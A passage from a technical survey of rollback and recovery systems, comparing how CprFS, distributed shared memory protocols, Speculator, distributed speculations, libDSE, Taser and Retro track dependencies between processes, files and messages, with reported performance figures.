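Matthews measured the overhead with Columnsort, which arranges data in columns and alternates between sorting each column and moving data between columns. Four threads sorted two megabytes of random numbers. Each thread was responsible for one 512-kilobyte file, but wrote to the other threads' files when the data moved. The sort had eight phases, and each thread took eight checkpoints, for a total of 32 per run.

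Without checkpoints, the sort read or wrote 34,816 disk blocks of one kilobyte each. Each checkpoint added 3,879 block writes on average, bringing the total to 158,944. Matthews calculated that AIPC would need 188,388, or about 18.5% more.

Many of the prototype's extra writes had little to do with the data. On a disk of the default size, 16 gigabytes, each checkpoint writes a fixed 2,060 blocks in addition to the data, nearly all of them for a map of which blocks are free. Matthews noted that on a disk reserved for one computation, a single pointer could replace the map, which would reduce the fixed writes to four blocks.

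The difference in time looks much larger. Matthews calculated 295 seconds of disk access for the prototype and 1,562 seconds for AIPC, against 289 seconds for the sort without checkpoints. Matthews calculated these times from a disk manufacturer's data sheet, which lists about 8.29 milliseconds to reach a block elsewhere on the disk and 0.05 milliseconds to write a block once the disk is in position. The log-structured system writes its checkpoints in long runs, so it has the longer delay only once per checkpoint.

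For AIPC, however, the calculation assumes 8.29 milliseconds for every block, even when a server copies a whole file. Matthews acknowledged that modern Unix file systems try to keep a file's blocks close together, which would make such copies faster, so the real gap was probably much smaller than five to one. But the test also favored AIPC, which copies whole files, because the files were small and the threads rewrote most of their contents. AIPC would do much worse with a very large file that changes only slightly between checkpoints.

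### Holding changes back until the checkpoint

Another approach is to hide a change from other processes until rollback can no longer undo it. CprFS, a file system for parallel programs that Xue and colleagues presented in 2008, holds each process's changes on that process's own machine and writes them to the shared storage at the next checkpoint. If the process fails first, CprFS discards them, so processes on other machines never see a value that the rollback erases. Database transactions hide changes in a similar way, but usually for milliseconds rather than the minutes or hours between checkpoints.

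The delay causes trouble when one process needs another's new data, because the shared file still contains the old version. CprFS cannot prevent this but can detect it by recording which parts of each file a process reads and writes, then comparing these records across machines before making the changes final. It reports a conflict if processes on different machines used the same part of a file and at least one of them wrote to it.

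After a conflict, CprFS discards the changes and the program restarts in a second mode. In this mode the processes write directly to the shared files, and CprFS saves a copy of each file before its first change. It can then restore the files after a failure, but readers no longer have the protection that the delay gave them.

Xue and colleagues expected few conflicts, because most scientific programs give each process its own part of a file. The four real programs they tested had none. With regular checkpoints, these programs ran 3.6% faster on average than on the ordinary file system without checkpoints. The gain came from two programs that made many small writes, which CprFS combined into larger ones, while the other two ran 2–3% slower. A program that uses files to pass results between machines would gain much less, since it would soon cause a conflict and have to restart.

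CprFS also misses changes to memory-mapped files, which a program reads and writes as if they were part of its own memory. These changes do not go through the file operations that CprFS intercepts.

### Which memory messages matter

Distributed shared memory simulates a common memory by sending messages between machines. A recovery protocol that tracks these messages won't miss dependencies, as it can with shared files, but it will record far more of them than it needs.

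Janssens and Fuchs (1994), in *Checkpointing and Rollback Recovery in Distributed Shared Memory Systems*, worked out which messages could make a rollback necessary. In the systems they studied, the memory consists of pages. Each page has an owner, the machine responsible for its current contents, and a manager, the machine that keeps track of the owner. When machine B needs to read a page it does not have, it sends a request to the manager, M. M forwards the request to the owner, A, and A sends the page to B.

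Suppose B then rolls back to a point before the read. Under the rule for messages, M has received a request that B never sent, so M must roll back, and then so must A. But M only forwarded the request, and A only added B to its list of machines that have the page. An extra name on this list is harmless, because its only effect is that A may later tell B to discard a page B does not have. B can ask for the page again.

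If A rolls back instead, B may hold contents that A has not written in the restored history, so the dependency from A to B is real. It is the only one that remains of the six that Janssens and Fuchs counted for the read, one in each direction between every pair of machines.

Writing is harder because ownership moves with the page. If the manager rolls back, its record of a page's owner may be wrong, and the 1994 design still recorded some extra dependencies to handle this. *Ensuring Correct Rollback Recovery in Distributed Shared Memory Systems* (Janssens and Fuchs, 1995) removed these dependencies by giving each page a number that increases whenever its ownership changes. Each machine saves the numbers for its pages with its checkpoints. After a rollback, the manager collects every machine's number for the page and treats the machine with the highest number as the owner.

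| Message | Does it create a lasting dependency? |
|---|---|
| A machine asks for a page | No, it can ask again |
| The manager forwards the request | No, the ownership numbers identify the owner |
| The owner sends the page | Yes, the receiver depends on the sender |
| The new owner tells others to discard their copies | No, they can request the page again |

### When it is safe to ignore the rest

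The other messages matter while an exchange is in progress. If B has requested a page and A rolls back before sending it, A loses its record of the request and B waits forever. This can't happen once B has received the page. Janssens and Fuchs therefore require each exchange to be *atomic*, meaning that after a recovery it has either finished completely or not happened at all.

Before taking a checkpoint, a machine finishes any exchange in progress. A rollback cannot wait for this, so each request has a number, and a machine rejects a reply to a request it no longer has a record of making. If a machine is still waiting for a reply when it is notified that another machine has rolled back, it starts a timer and rolls back too if no reply arrives in time. Together with the ownership numbers, these rules make it safe to track only the page transfers.

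Janssens and Fuchs tested the idea with records of every memory access made by five parallel programs on a seven-processor computer. The programs included a simulation of bodies moving under gravity and several circuit-design tools, and each made between 88 million and 150 million accesses. They replayed the records in a simulated shared-memory system with page sizes from 4 bytes to 4 kilobytes. The system sent about 10,000 messages per million memory accesses. The ordinary rule treats each message as a dependency, and counting only page transfers reduced the number of dependencies by a factor of about 3.5.

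The simulation counted dependencies, not rollbacks, so it does not show how much less work a failure would destroy. If all machines take checkpoints at about the same rate, most messages do not force an extra rollback, because they are sent and received between the same two rounds of checkpoints. Some of the remaining dependencies are also false, because each transfer of a page counts as a dependency even when the two processes use different variables on it, just as a read of an unrelated file does in Matthews's design.

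A second version reduced the number of dependencies by a further factor of about three. It used *lazy release consistency*, in which a process receives other processes' changes only when it acquires a lock, so dependencies arise only then. However, each dependency applied in both directions, because the system could not recover all its information about the pages independently. This version also relied on programmers to use locks wherever processes shared data.

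AIPC could use the same distinction between requests and data. A reader withdrawing its request would not force a file server to roll back, as long as the server finished each exchange before taking a checkpoint and no process could be left waiting for a reply. Only writes and the data sent to readers would then create dependencies.

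## Speculator: an operating system that follows dependencies through files

AIPC and Matthews's file system recorded dependencies only when processes used a particular file server or file system. An operating system can record more because its kernel, the central part that carries out programs' requests, handles files, pipes, signals and most other channels between processes on one machine. *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System* (Nightingale, Chen and Flinn, 2005) describes Speculator, which adds about 7,500 lines of code to the Linux kernel to follow dependencies through these channels.

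Speculator uses rollback to make programs faster, not to recover from crashes. When a program opens a file stored on a remote server, its machine may already have a copy but must first check with the server that the copy is current. Under the Network File System (NFS), closing a changed file takes at least two exchanges with the server and one write to the server's disk. In both cases, the program does nothing until the server responds.

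With Speculator, the file system guesses the server's answer, for example that the local copy is current. The kernel checkpoints the program and lets it continue. If the guess is right, the kernel discards the checkpoint. If it is wrong, the kernel returns the program to the checkpoint, and the program repeats the request with the correct data.

The guesses are usually right because two machines rarely change the same file at the same time. Checkpoints are also fast because the kernel copies a part of the program's memory only when the program changes it. A checkpoint took 52 microseconds for a small process and 6.3 milliseconds for a 64-megabyte one.

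### Two correctness rules

A process or file is *speculative* while it depends on a guess that the server has not yet confirmed. Nightingale and colleagues consider speculative execution correct if it follows two rules. First, speculative state must never reach the user or an external device, which is a form of output commit. Second, a process must not view speculative state unless it already depends on that state. If another process tries to read a speculative file, the kernel must either make that process wait or checkpoint it and make it speculative too.

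To do this, the kernel keeps an undo log for every speculative object, including processes. An entry in a file's log describes how to reverse a change, while an entry in a process's log contains a checkpoint. Each entry also lists the guesses that the object began to depend on at that point. If *D*(*P*) and *D*(*X*) are the sets of unconfirmed guesses on which process *P* and object *X* depend, dependencies spread in two ways:

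- When *P* modifies *X*, the new entry in *X*'s log lists the guesses in *D*(*P*) that are not in *D*(*X*).
- When *P* observes *X*, the new entry in *P*'s log lists the guesses in *D*(*X*) that are not in *D*(*P*).

*P* does not need a new checkpoint if it already depends on all of *X*'s guesses.

Almost every operation that modifies an object also reveals something about it, so both rules usually apply. For example, a process that only writes to a file still learns whether it has permission to write, which may depend on what another process did earlier.

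### Two processes write to one file

Nightingale and colleagues illustrate the rules with processes 8000 and 8001, which each check a different file on the server. The kernel lets process 8000 continue on guess 1 and process 8001 on guess 2. Both processes then write to the same local file, which the kernel identifies by its inode number, 3556. The table shows the three undo logs, with the guess for each entry in brackets.

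| Step | Process 8000 | File 3556 | Process 8001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check files on the server | checkpoint (1) | empty | checkpoint (2) |
| 8000 writes to the file | checkpoint (1) | reverse 8000's write (1) | checkpoint (2) |
| 8001 writes to the file | checkpoint (1) | reverse 8000's write (1), reverse 8001's write (2) | checkpoint (2), second checkpoint (1) |
| Guess 1 fails | empty | empty | checkpoint (2) |

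When guess 1 fails, process 8000 returns to its checkpoint and repeats its request to the server. The kernel reverses both writes to the file, starting with the newer one. Process 8001 returns to its second checkpoint, which the kernel took when the process wrote to the file, so it keeps its earlier work and repeats only the write. The kernel completes all three rollbacks before any other process can see a mix of old and new states.

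If guess 2 had failed instead, process 8001 would have returned to its first checkpoint, and the kernel would have undone only 8001's write. Process 8000 would have continued, because it had not read the file since 8001 changed it.

A protocol that recorded only messages would have left 8001 alone when guess 1 failed. Speculator would also have handled the earlier price file correctly if P had written 120 to it while depending on a guess. Q would have become speculative when it read the file, and the kernel would have held back Q's order to the supplier. If the guess had then failed, the kernel would have restored the file to 90 and rolled Q back to the point just before its read.

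This protection ends when the server confirms the guess, because the kernel then deletes the log entries. Speculator therefore can't reverse a mistake that somebody discovers an hour later. It also can't return programs to their checkpoints after the machine crashes, because it keeps them only in memory.

### Following a channel or waiting

Nightingale and colleagues observed that it is always correct to make a speculative process wait until the server has confirmed or rejected its guesses. Their first version did this at every system call (a program's request to the kernel). They then made exceptions for calls they could show were safe, such as one that returns the process's own ID, and for channels where they had added an undo log. An overlooked channel would therefore slow a program down but not make its results wrong.

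| Channel | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Files on the remote server | Tracks dependencies, and discards the local copy if a guess fails |
| Files in local memory | Logs how to reverse each change |
| Files on a local disk (ext3) | Keeps speculative changes in memory until the server confirms the guess |
| Pipes and fifos, which carry data between processes | Puts back data that a process has read, or removes data it has written |
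| Unix sockets, which connect processes on one machine | Tracks dependencies between the processes and the sockets |
| Signals, which notify a process of an event | Holds the signal until the receiver can take a checkpoint |
| Starting a process (fork) | Gives the child its parent's dependencies, and destroys the child if a guess fails |
| Ending a process (exit) | Reserves the process's number in case it has to come back |
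| Screen and network output | Stores the output until the server confirms the guesses it depends on |
| System V communication, futexes and writable shared memory | Makes the process wait |
| File systems without support for Speculator | Makes the process wait |

Signals were difficult to handle because they can arrive while the receiver is partway through a system call. Restarting the call could repeat work already done, while resuming it halfway would leave the process without locks it had held. The kernel therefore delivers a speculative signal only when the receiver is about to leave the kernel, a point where a checkpoint is safe.

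Speculator could not run multithreaded programs speculatively, because threads share writable memory and wait for one another using futexes, a Linux mechanism. Nightingale and colleagues planned to support these programs by checkpointing all of a program's threads together, so that Speculator would not have to track every memory access.

The kernel first checks that it will be able to deliver screen or network output, then puts the output in a queue attached to the process's latest checkpoint. It can release the output as soon as the server has confirmed the guesses made before it, even if the process has made more guesses since. If any of those earlier guesses was wrong, the kernel discards the output. The process has to wait before some operations, such as rebooting the machine, because the kernel can neither reverse them nor queue them for later.

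Several guesses can share one checkpoint if the earlier ones only read data. This saves time when the guesses are right, but a process must repeat more work if a later one is wrong. Speculator limits the repeated work by taking a new checkpoint when the last one is more than 500 milliseconds old. It also allows no more than 2,000 unconfirmed guesses at once, to limit their use of memory and processor time.

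### The count of free disk blocks

Every ext3 disk has a count of its free blocks. A speculative process that adds a block to a file changes this count, so the count becomes speculative too. Under the rules above, any other process that used the disk would then observe the count and become speculative, even if it worked on an unrelated file.

Nightingale and colleagues avoided these false dependencies by letting processes observe the free-block count and a few similar structures without becoming speculative. They argued that programs outside the kernel seldom look at these structures, and that the effect is usually unimportant when they do. A rollback might change the inode number a new file receives, for example, but this rarely matters as long as the number is unique. The exception leaves a small hidden channel, since a program could decide not to save a large file because there is too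 little free space, and a rollback could then free the blocks it needed.

The kernel also has to write the count to disk from time to time, or a crash could destroy a lot of data. If speculative processes kept changing the count, it might never be safe to write. The kernel therefore keeps two versions, one with speculative changes and one without, and writes only the second to disk.

Suppose the disk has 1,000 free blocks, and speculative process A takes three and speculative process B takes five. The speculative count falls to 992, while the non-speculative count stays at 1,000. If B's guess is right, the kernel subtracts five from the non-speculative count, which becomes 995. If A's guess is wrong, the kernel adds three to the speculative count, which also becomes 995. Restoring the speculative count from before A's change would have set it to 1,000 and wrongly counted B's five blocks as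 free. Adding three works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order, and the design relies on this for every structure it handles this way.

### What the guesses saved

Nightingale and colleagues added Speculator to NFS and to their own Blue File System (BlueFS). BlueFS gives stronger guarantees than NFS. In BlueFS, a program that reads a file always gets the latest changes made on any machine, and no change appears complete until it is safe on the server's disk.

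They tested both with one client and one server, each with a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4 processor and two gigabytes of memory, on a 100-megabit network. In half of the tests they added delays so that a round trip between client and server took 30 milliseconds, as it might over a long distance. The PostMark test creates 500 small files, performs 500 operations on them and deletes them. The other test unpacks, configures and compiles the Apache web server, then removes its files. The table compares the speculative systems with ordinary NFS, using averages over five runs.

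| Test | Network | NFS with Speculator | BlueFS with Speculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostMark | local | 2.5 times faster | 53% faster |
| PostMark | 30 ms delay | 24 times faster | 49 times faster |
| Apache | local | 2 times faster | 66% faster |
| Apache | 30 ms delay | 14 times faster | 12 times faster |

Some of this came from fewer disk writes as well as from avoiding waits. Because a program could send many requests without waiting for replies, the server could save up to 100 changes with one disk write. PostMark is a single process, so it doesn't measure the value of following dependencies between processes. The Apache test starts many processes that communicate through pipes, signals and temporary files. When Nightingale and colleagues made processes wait at these channels instead of following dependencies through them, the test ran slower, especially with the 30-millisecond delay.

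Nearly all the guesses in these tests were right. To measure how much wrong guesses slowed the system, the researchers put out-of-date copies of the Apache source files on the client and compiled Apache again. Even when all 758 files used in the compilation were out of date, NFS with Speculator was 31% faster than ordinary NFS on the local network and more than 11 times faster with the delay. There were only about 360 rollbacks, because one rollback could correct several files opened in quick succession. But the client had spare processor time for the repeated work, and a busy machine might gain less.

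### The edge of one kernel

Speculator relies on every access going through one kernel. A process can change writable shared memory without making a system call, which is also why CprFS missed changes to memory-mapped files. Speculator handles this case by making the process wait.

The kernel also cannot control other machines. Suppose a program lists a directory from its local copy and saves the list in a file on the server. If a program on a second machine reads that file, it depends on the first machine's guess that its copy of the directory was current. The two kernels would have to coordinate a rollback if the guess were wrong.

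Nightingale and colleagues avoided this by having the server check the guess before making the change. In BlueFS, the first machine sends the version number of its copy of the directory. The server compares this with the current version and rejects the new file if they differ. It also rejects any change that depends on a guess it has already rejected. The server therefore never stores speculative data, and only the machine that made the guess has to roll back.

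This works because the server always has the correct version of its own files. The server cannot check a guess about another server's files, so Speculator assumes that each client uses only one file server at a time.

### Speculations that spread between machines

*Distributed Speculations* (Ţăpuş, California Institute of Technology, 2006) lets other machines join a speculation and roll back with it. The program itself decides when to begin a speculation, and later commits or aborts it. After an abort, it can do something different instead of repeating the request. For example, a customer's program might reserve a flight and a hotel, assuming the prices will be acceptable, and try other agents if they are not.

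Ţăpuş built a version of the Linux kernel that adds the speculation's identifier to every network packet a speculative process sends. When a process on another machine reads a message from that process, its kernel checkpoints the reading process and adds it to the speculation. If the speculation aborts, the reading process returns to the checkpoint and waits for a message again. The kernels send each other notices of commits and aborts by multicast, which sends one message to a group of machines.

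The identifier is useful only if the receiving kernel recognises it. An ordinary machine usually ignores it and delivers the message, so a process there can act on speculative data with no record of the dependency. Speculator's kernel would have held the message back. The prototype also left out printing and other operations on external devices.

For files and other shared objects, Ţăpuş set out rules similar to Speculator's. A process joins a speculation when it reads an object in that speculation, and an object joins when a process in the speculation writes to it. A process that writes to an object in a speculation also has to join, because a rollback would otherwise erase the write without giving the process a chance to redo it.

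In the simpler version of this model, each process and object can belong to only one speculation. If a process uses an object from a different speculation, the two speculations merge. All the processes that began them must then commit, and any one of those processes can abort the merged speculation. In the example with file 3556, guesses 1 and 2 would merge when process 8001 wrote to the file. If guess 2 then failed, process 8000 would have to roll back, whereas Speculator would let it continue. Ţăpuş also described nested speculations, which can avoid some of this unnecessary rollback but make the model much more complex.

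The kernel prototype covered messages, and support for files was planned for a separate file system, MojaveFS. MojaveFS would log changes to its own files until a speculation committed, but programs or their libraries would have to handle files stored elsewhere. *Speculations*, a two-page summary of the work by Ţăpuş and Hickey, still lists rollback of files and propagation through them as work in progress.

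Ţăpuş measured the overhead on one machine with a program that changed parts of a 128-megabyte array. Speculation slowed the program by at most 21%, and beginning, committing or aborting a speculation took less than two milliseconds. The tests did not include rollbacks across several machines, where the kernels would also have to exchange messages and more processes would lose work.

### libDSE and services with private storage

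Companies often divide an online application into many small services that run on different machines. To survive crashes, a travel site might save the result of a hotel reservation before it requests a flight, then save the flight result before it requests a car. Systems that do this automatically provide *durable execution*. Each save adds a delay, so a long chain of services can be slow.

*Distributed Speculative Execution for Resilient Cloud Applications* (Li, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2026) presents libDSE, a library that lets services continue before their results are safely stored. The services proceed on the guess that none of them will crash before saving its work. If one does, the services that depend on the lost work have to roll back. The library withholds results from users until they can no longer be rolled back.

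libDSE follows messages, much like the numbered checkpoints of Bhargava and Lian. Each message carries the sender's identity, the number of its current save period and a count of the failures so far. When a service accepts the message, the library records that the service's current period depends on the sender's. This also covers decisions in which no data passes on. If a service receives a confirmation from A and therefore calls B, the call depends on A even if it contains none of A's data.

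A central coordinator collects these records. Suppose a counter service increases its total to 8 and a logging service records the new total, but the counter crashes before saving it and restarts at 7. The coordinator follows the dependency to the logging service and rolls that service back to a state from before it recorded the 8. All the work a service did in one save period rolls back together, even if only one message caused the problem. Li and colleagues accepted these false dependencies because tracking every message separately would slow normal operation and complicate recovery.

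To prevent the domino effect, a service in period *y* may accept a message from period *n* only if

*y* ≥ *n*

Otherwise, the service first begins a save and moves to a later period, but need not wait for the save to finish. Its work in any period then depends only on work from periods with the same or a lower number. The failure count works like the rollback count proposed earlier for the factory database. A service discards messages from before the latest recovery. If the sender has recovered from a failure that the receiving service has not yet dealt with, the receiving service delays the message.

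Unlike Speculator, libDSE requires changes to the programs. Each participating service must:

- save its state as a numbered version, restore an earlier version on request, list the versions it has and accept notice of which ones it can delete
- divide its work into *actions*, which never overlap with a save or a rollback
- run long tasks in separate threads that communicate with the rest of the service only through tracked messages
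- attach the dependency information to its messages, and discard any message whose sender has rolled back
- keep its data in storage that other services cannot access directly

A service must also restart within a limited time after a crash and make sure its old and new copies never write to storage at the same time. Li and colleagues needed about 200 lines of code to adapt an existing log and about 400 for a database of simple records. Older programs that don't keep their state clearly separated may need much more work.

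In tests on Microsoft's Azure cloud, a travel reservation passed through up to ten services. For the longest chains of services, libDSE reduced the delay by about a factor of ten compared with the same system without speculation. When the researchers stopped one machine in a different test, both versions took about ten seconds to recover, mostly because the cloud had to start a replacement. Simulated failures that needed no replacement caused delays of a few hundred milliseconds. Tracking reduced a service's maximum throughput by less than 5%, but an optional component that automatically attaches the tracking information raised the loss to about 25%.

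Li and colleagues expect little benefit where computation takes much longer than saving, as with AI agents that explore possible solutions. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes a Linux mechanism for such agents. It gives each attempt its own isolated view of the files and keeps the first attempt to commit, so there is no shared unfinished work to track.

Some services that an application needs will not support libDSE. Before calling one, such as an outside payment service, a program can use a *barrier*, which makes it wait until all the work it depends on is safely stored. Speculator uses the same policy for channels it cannot follow. Waiting gives up the time saved by speculation at that point.

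The rule about private storage does not cover a database shared by several speculative services, like the one in the 1993 factory. Li and colleagues suggest that such a database could take part if it tracked dependencies itself. libDSE cannot track them for the database because it records only messages between services that use the library. Dependencies that pass through an ordinary database therefore still go unrecorded. If services waited at a barrier before each write, the data would depend only on work that was already safely stored, though there would still be no record of which services read it.

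## Retro: undoing one action on a machine others have kept using

Speculator can roll a program back only until the server confirms its guess, usually well under a second later. A break-in or an administrator's mistake may go unnoticed for weeks while other people read and change the affected files. In 2011, intruders broke into the servers of kernel.org, which distributes the Linux kernel. According to *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014), the administrators noticed 17 days later. They reinstalled every suspect server and restored the data from the last backup before the attack, so users lost everything they had saved since that backup.

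Returning the whole machine to an old checkpoint removes the attack, but it also discards all later work, even work the attack didn't affect. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a Linux system that undoes one harmful action and its consequences and keeps the rest. Retro reruns any legitimate work that the action influenced. It aims to give the machine's files the contents they would have had without the harmful action.

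In the main example, an attacker called Eve gains full control of a machine. Eve adds an account to the password file, which lists the machine's users, and installs a program for controlling the machine remotely. Eve also adds a line to texi2pdf, a script that turns LaTeX documents into PDFs, that restarts the program whenever somebody runs the script. The administrator, unaware of this, creates an account for a new user, Alice, who logs in and uses texi2pdf to produce a document. The password file now contains both Alice's account and the account Eve added, and Alice has produced her document with a script that Eve altered.

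### Tracing and tainting

Two earlier tools recorded similar dependencies. One of them, BackTracker, logs how processes and files affect one another. An administrator gives it a symptom of an attack, such as a strange file, and it searches the log backwards for events that could have led to the symptom. This helps the administrator find the point of entry, but they still have to repair the damage themselves.

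*The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes Taser, which also searches forwards. Taser marks as *tainted* everything the attack may have influenced, and taint spreads through reads and writes much as dependencies do in Speculator. It then takes an old copy of each tainted file and repeats the recorded writes that came before the first tainted one. It never reruns programs, so it can't determine what they would have written without the attack.

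Tainting works badly for the password file. Every login reads it, so Eve's change taints every later session, and Taser would undo all the work done in those sessions. Goel and colleagues therefore let administrators list files that do not pass on taint and choose policies that ignore some kinds of dependency.

In one test of Taser, an attacker created an account, stored 500 illegal pictures and returned two days later to add two more. With the password file on the list, Taser no longer tainted innocent logins, but two of its three policies missed the second visit. The third caught it but would also have reverted seven legitimate changes when recovery took place a week after the attack. Goel and colleagues found that no policy was best in every case, and they compared the results of all three to decide what to undo.

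Kim and colleagues write that Taser wrongly rolls back hundreds or thousands of files. In Taser's own tests, a list of files and the default settings kept the number of wrongly reverted changes to 11 or fewer per attack. But someone has to choose the files by hand, and each file on the list becomes a hidden channel that an attacker can use.

### The action history graph

Retro records the machine's activity in an *action history graph*. The graph contains data objects, such as files, and actors, such as processes. Each actor performs a series of actions, and arrows connect every action to the objects it read or changed. The graph also keeps enough detail about each action for Retro to repeat it and to check whether it would receive the same data again. When a program reads from a file, Retro saves space by storing a short fingerprint of the data instead of a second copy.

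Every object also has checkpoints. For files, Retro uses snapshots of the file system, which many systems already take once a day. For a process, the only checkpoint is its state just before its program starts, because saving a half-finished process is difficult.

To begin a repair, the administrator finds the harmful action using a tool like BackTracker and restarts the machine to clear its memory. Retro then replaces the action with a harmless one. An unwanted write becomes a write of zero bytes, and a command that started malware becomes a command that does nothing.

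Retro then restores the objects that the action changed, using a checkpoint from before the change, and goes through the later actions on those objects in their original order. It repeats legitimate writes to rebuild each file. When a later action read from one of the objects, Retro compares the data with what that later action originally received. If the data differ, Retro restores that later action's other inputs and outputs to the same point in time, reruns it and follows its effects in the same way.

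| Event | Original run | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Eve changes the password file | Adds a line for Eve | Retro restores the file from a snapshot and adds nothing |
| The administrator creates Alice's account | The command reads the file and adds a line for Alice | The file differs, so Retro runs the command again and adds Alice's line to a file without Eve's |
| Alice logs in | The login program looks up Alice's line | Retro repeats the lookup, gets the same line and leaves the session alone |
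| Eve logs in with the new account | The login program finds Eve's line | The lookup finds nothing, and Retro asks the administrator whether to ignore the session |

A protocol that only rolls back would discard the administrator's command because the command read a file that Eve had changed. Retro runs that command again, so Alice keeps the account.

### Where the repair stops

Without some limit, a repair could spread from program to program until Retro had repeated most of the work since the attack. Retro therefore skips an action *a* when

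equiv(*a*) and state(*o*) ≥ *a* for every *o* in outputs(*a*) ∪ {actor(*a*)}

Here equiv(*a*) means that action *a* has the same inputs as in the original run, and state(*o*) is the point in the log that object *o* has reached in the repair. Retro treats an object it has not restored as up to date. The second condition is necessary because a file restored from an old snapshot lacks the later writes, even those whose inputs have not changed.

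If a program runs again and produces the same output as before, the repair goes no further along that path, because the inputs to the programs that used this output haven't changed. In the price file example, the repair would stop at the file if P's second run wrote 120 again. If P wrote 100 instead, and Q had saved its order to disk, Retro would run Q again with the new price.

After Retro restores the altered texi2pdf script, every past run of the script has a changed input. Retro runs the script again through a debugging interface that stops it at each system call. The clean script starts the same LaTeX programs in the same way, so Retro does not rerun them, which avoids most of the computation. The script no longer starts Eve's program, so Retro removes that step from the history and undoes its changes.

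Kim and colleagues measured the effect of the comparisons by turning them off. Retro then had to repair 874 processes, functions and files after Eve's attack, instead of 190. After a simpler attack, in which an intruder changed the administrator's password, the comparisons reduced the number from 724 to 7. They made no difference when the attacker replaced the program that handles remote logins, because every later session depended on it.

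### One password file, many logins

Comparing inputs would help much less if Retro could only compare whole files. A login reads the entire password file, so adding a line for any user changes the login's input. Retro deals with this by describing the same object or activity at several levels of detail, a technique called *refinement*.

Retro handles the password file by dividing the program that reads it. The login program finds a user's entry by calling a standard library function, getpwnam, and Retro records each call as a separate actor. The function depends on the whole file, but the rest of the program depends only on the entry the function returns. After removing Eve's line, Retro runs the function again for Alice. It returns the same entry, so Retro does not rerun the rest of her login.

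Retro also records each system call as a separate actor, so it can rebuild a file by repeating an old write without rerunning the whole program that issued the write.

Retro's graph represents each file name in a directory as a separate object. A program that opens one file depends on that name, while a program that lists the whole directory depends on every name in it. Many programs keep temporary files in /tmp. If the graph treated that directory as a single object, every process that used it would seem to depend on all the others. Speculator had a similar problem with its count of free disk blocks, and ignored the dependency.

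The kernel handles every change to a directory, so Retro can track which names changed. Retro could not safely divide the password file by user in the same way, because an attacker can write to the file without calling the library function, and a record that relied on the function would omit that write. For the same reason, Retro keeps a coarse record of every dependency alongside the detailed one. During a repair, it uses the coarse record if something may have changed the object in a way the detailed record doesn't cover.

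This is safer than Taser's list of ignored files, because Retro checks that a dependency made no difference before disregarding it. But the check is reliable only if the library function affects the program solely through its return value. If getpwnam had a bug that Eve could exploit by adding a line to the password file, she could take over the login program while the function still returned the correct entry for Alice.

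Refinement does not help with memory-mapped files, because programs read and write them without making system calls. Retro assumes that every step of a process depends on all the files the process has mapped, and may change any of them that the process can write to. This can create false dependencies, but it avoids the gap that CprFS had.

### Ten attacks

Kim and colleagues collected real attacks by connecting a machine to the internet for three weeks and letting it accept any password for the administrator's account. They chose two of these attacks, designed two difficult ones themselves and added six cases from the Taser paper, two of which began with an administrator's mistake.

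| Case | Origin | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder changes the administrator's password | Real | Tell Retro to ignore a conflict over a login |
| Intruder erases log entries | Real | Nothing |
| Eve adds an account and alters texi2pdf | Designed | Confirm that Retro need not repeat Eve's session |
| Attacker replaces the remote login program | Designed | Redo the affected login sessions |
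| Attacker stores illegal files | Taser | Nothing |
| Attacker deletes a user's files | Taser | Nothing |
| Student changes grades, accomplice copies them | Taser | Nothing |
| Attacker changes database records | Taser | Nothing |
| Administrator installs the wrong browser plugin | Taser | Redo the browsing, or ignore it |
| Administrator sets a weak password, attacker guesses it | Taser | Confirm that Retro can ignore the attacker's session |

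Retro removed the unwanted effects in all ten cases and kept the legitimate changes, except for work that the user had to redo. Kim and colleagues count six cases that needed no user input, two in which the user had to confirm that a session belonged to the attacker, and two in which the user had to redo work. Their detailed results show only five cases without input, because in the sixth the user had to resolve a conflict after the password change.

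The grades case shows the advantage of running commands again. A student made a professor's grade file accessible to others and changed it, and an accomplice then copied it. Retro restored the file's permissions and reran the accomplice's copy command, which failed, so the copy disappeared. Taser's most permissive policy missed the copy because it ignored dependencies created by reading a file's contents.

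The comparison with Taser is less fair in the database case. In Taser's test, remote clients kept updating a MySQL server after the attack, and Taser could not recover those changes. Kim and colleagues tested Retro with SQLite, which keeps a database in an ordinary file, and had a user on the same machine update it with a script. Retro only had to restore the file and rerun the script.

There was also little legitimate activity for the repairs to preserve. The workload for the real and designed attacks made 16,239 system calls, while compiling the Linux kernel once makes more than five million. The tests therefore show little about how many conflicts would build up on a busy machine over several weeks.

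### Slower programs and large logs

Retro slowed programs by 35 to 127% when it shared a single processor core with them. A second core took over much of the logging.

| Workload | Without Retro | With Retro, one core | With Retro, two cores | Log per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 295 seconds | 557 seconds | 351 seconds | 100–150 GB |
| Web server sending small files | 7,260 requests per second | 3,195 | 5,453 | 100–150 GB |
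| Conference website | 20.4 requests per second | 15.1 | 20.0 | 4 GB |

The lowest slowdown and the smallest log both come from HotCRP, a website where researchers submit papers to conferences. Kim and colleagues simulated the requests from the last 30 minutes before the deadline of a 2007 operating systems conference, and scaled the result up to a day. Traffic was probably heavier than usual just before the deadline, so the site might produce smaller logs on an ordinary day. HotCRP spends much of its time on computation, whereas Retro slows programs mainly by recording their system calls, so a server that makes more of these calls would slow down more.

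The size of the log determines how far back Retro can go. A two-terabyte disk, which cost about $100 in 2010, could hold more than a year of the conference site's logs but only about two weeks of the heavier logs. Once Retro deletes the logs from the time of a break-in, it can no longer undo the break-in directly, but it may still be able to undo the attacker's later actions.

A small repair is fast even when Retro's log is large. In one test, an attacker added a line to a log file that a legitimate program later changed. Retro repaired this in 0.3 seconds when it had recorded nothing else. With a kernel compilation running at the same time, Retro's log was about 10,000 times larger, but the repair took only 4.7 seconds.

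### Effects that have left the machine

Retro restores files, but it can't erase what a user has already seen or what another computer has already received. It offsets some of these effects with a new action, called *compensation*. If a repaired program would have printed something different on a user's screen, Retro emails the user the difference between the two versions. In the file deletion test, the user received a corrected directory listing that included the missing files. The email does not reverse anything the user did after reading the first version.

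If the repair changes the data that a program sent over a network, Retro offers the user or administrator three choices:

- ignore the change, which is suitable for the attacker's own connections
- send the new data and wait for a reply, which is suitable for requests that are safe to repeat, such as looking up a web address
- resolve the problem by hand, for example when the machine would have given a different answer to an incoming email connection

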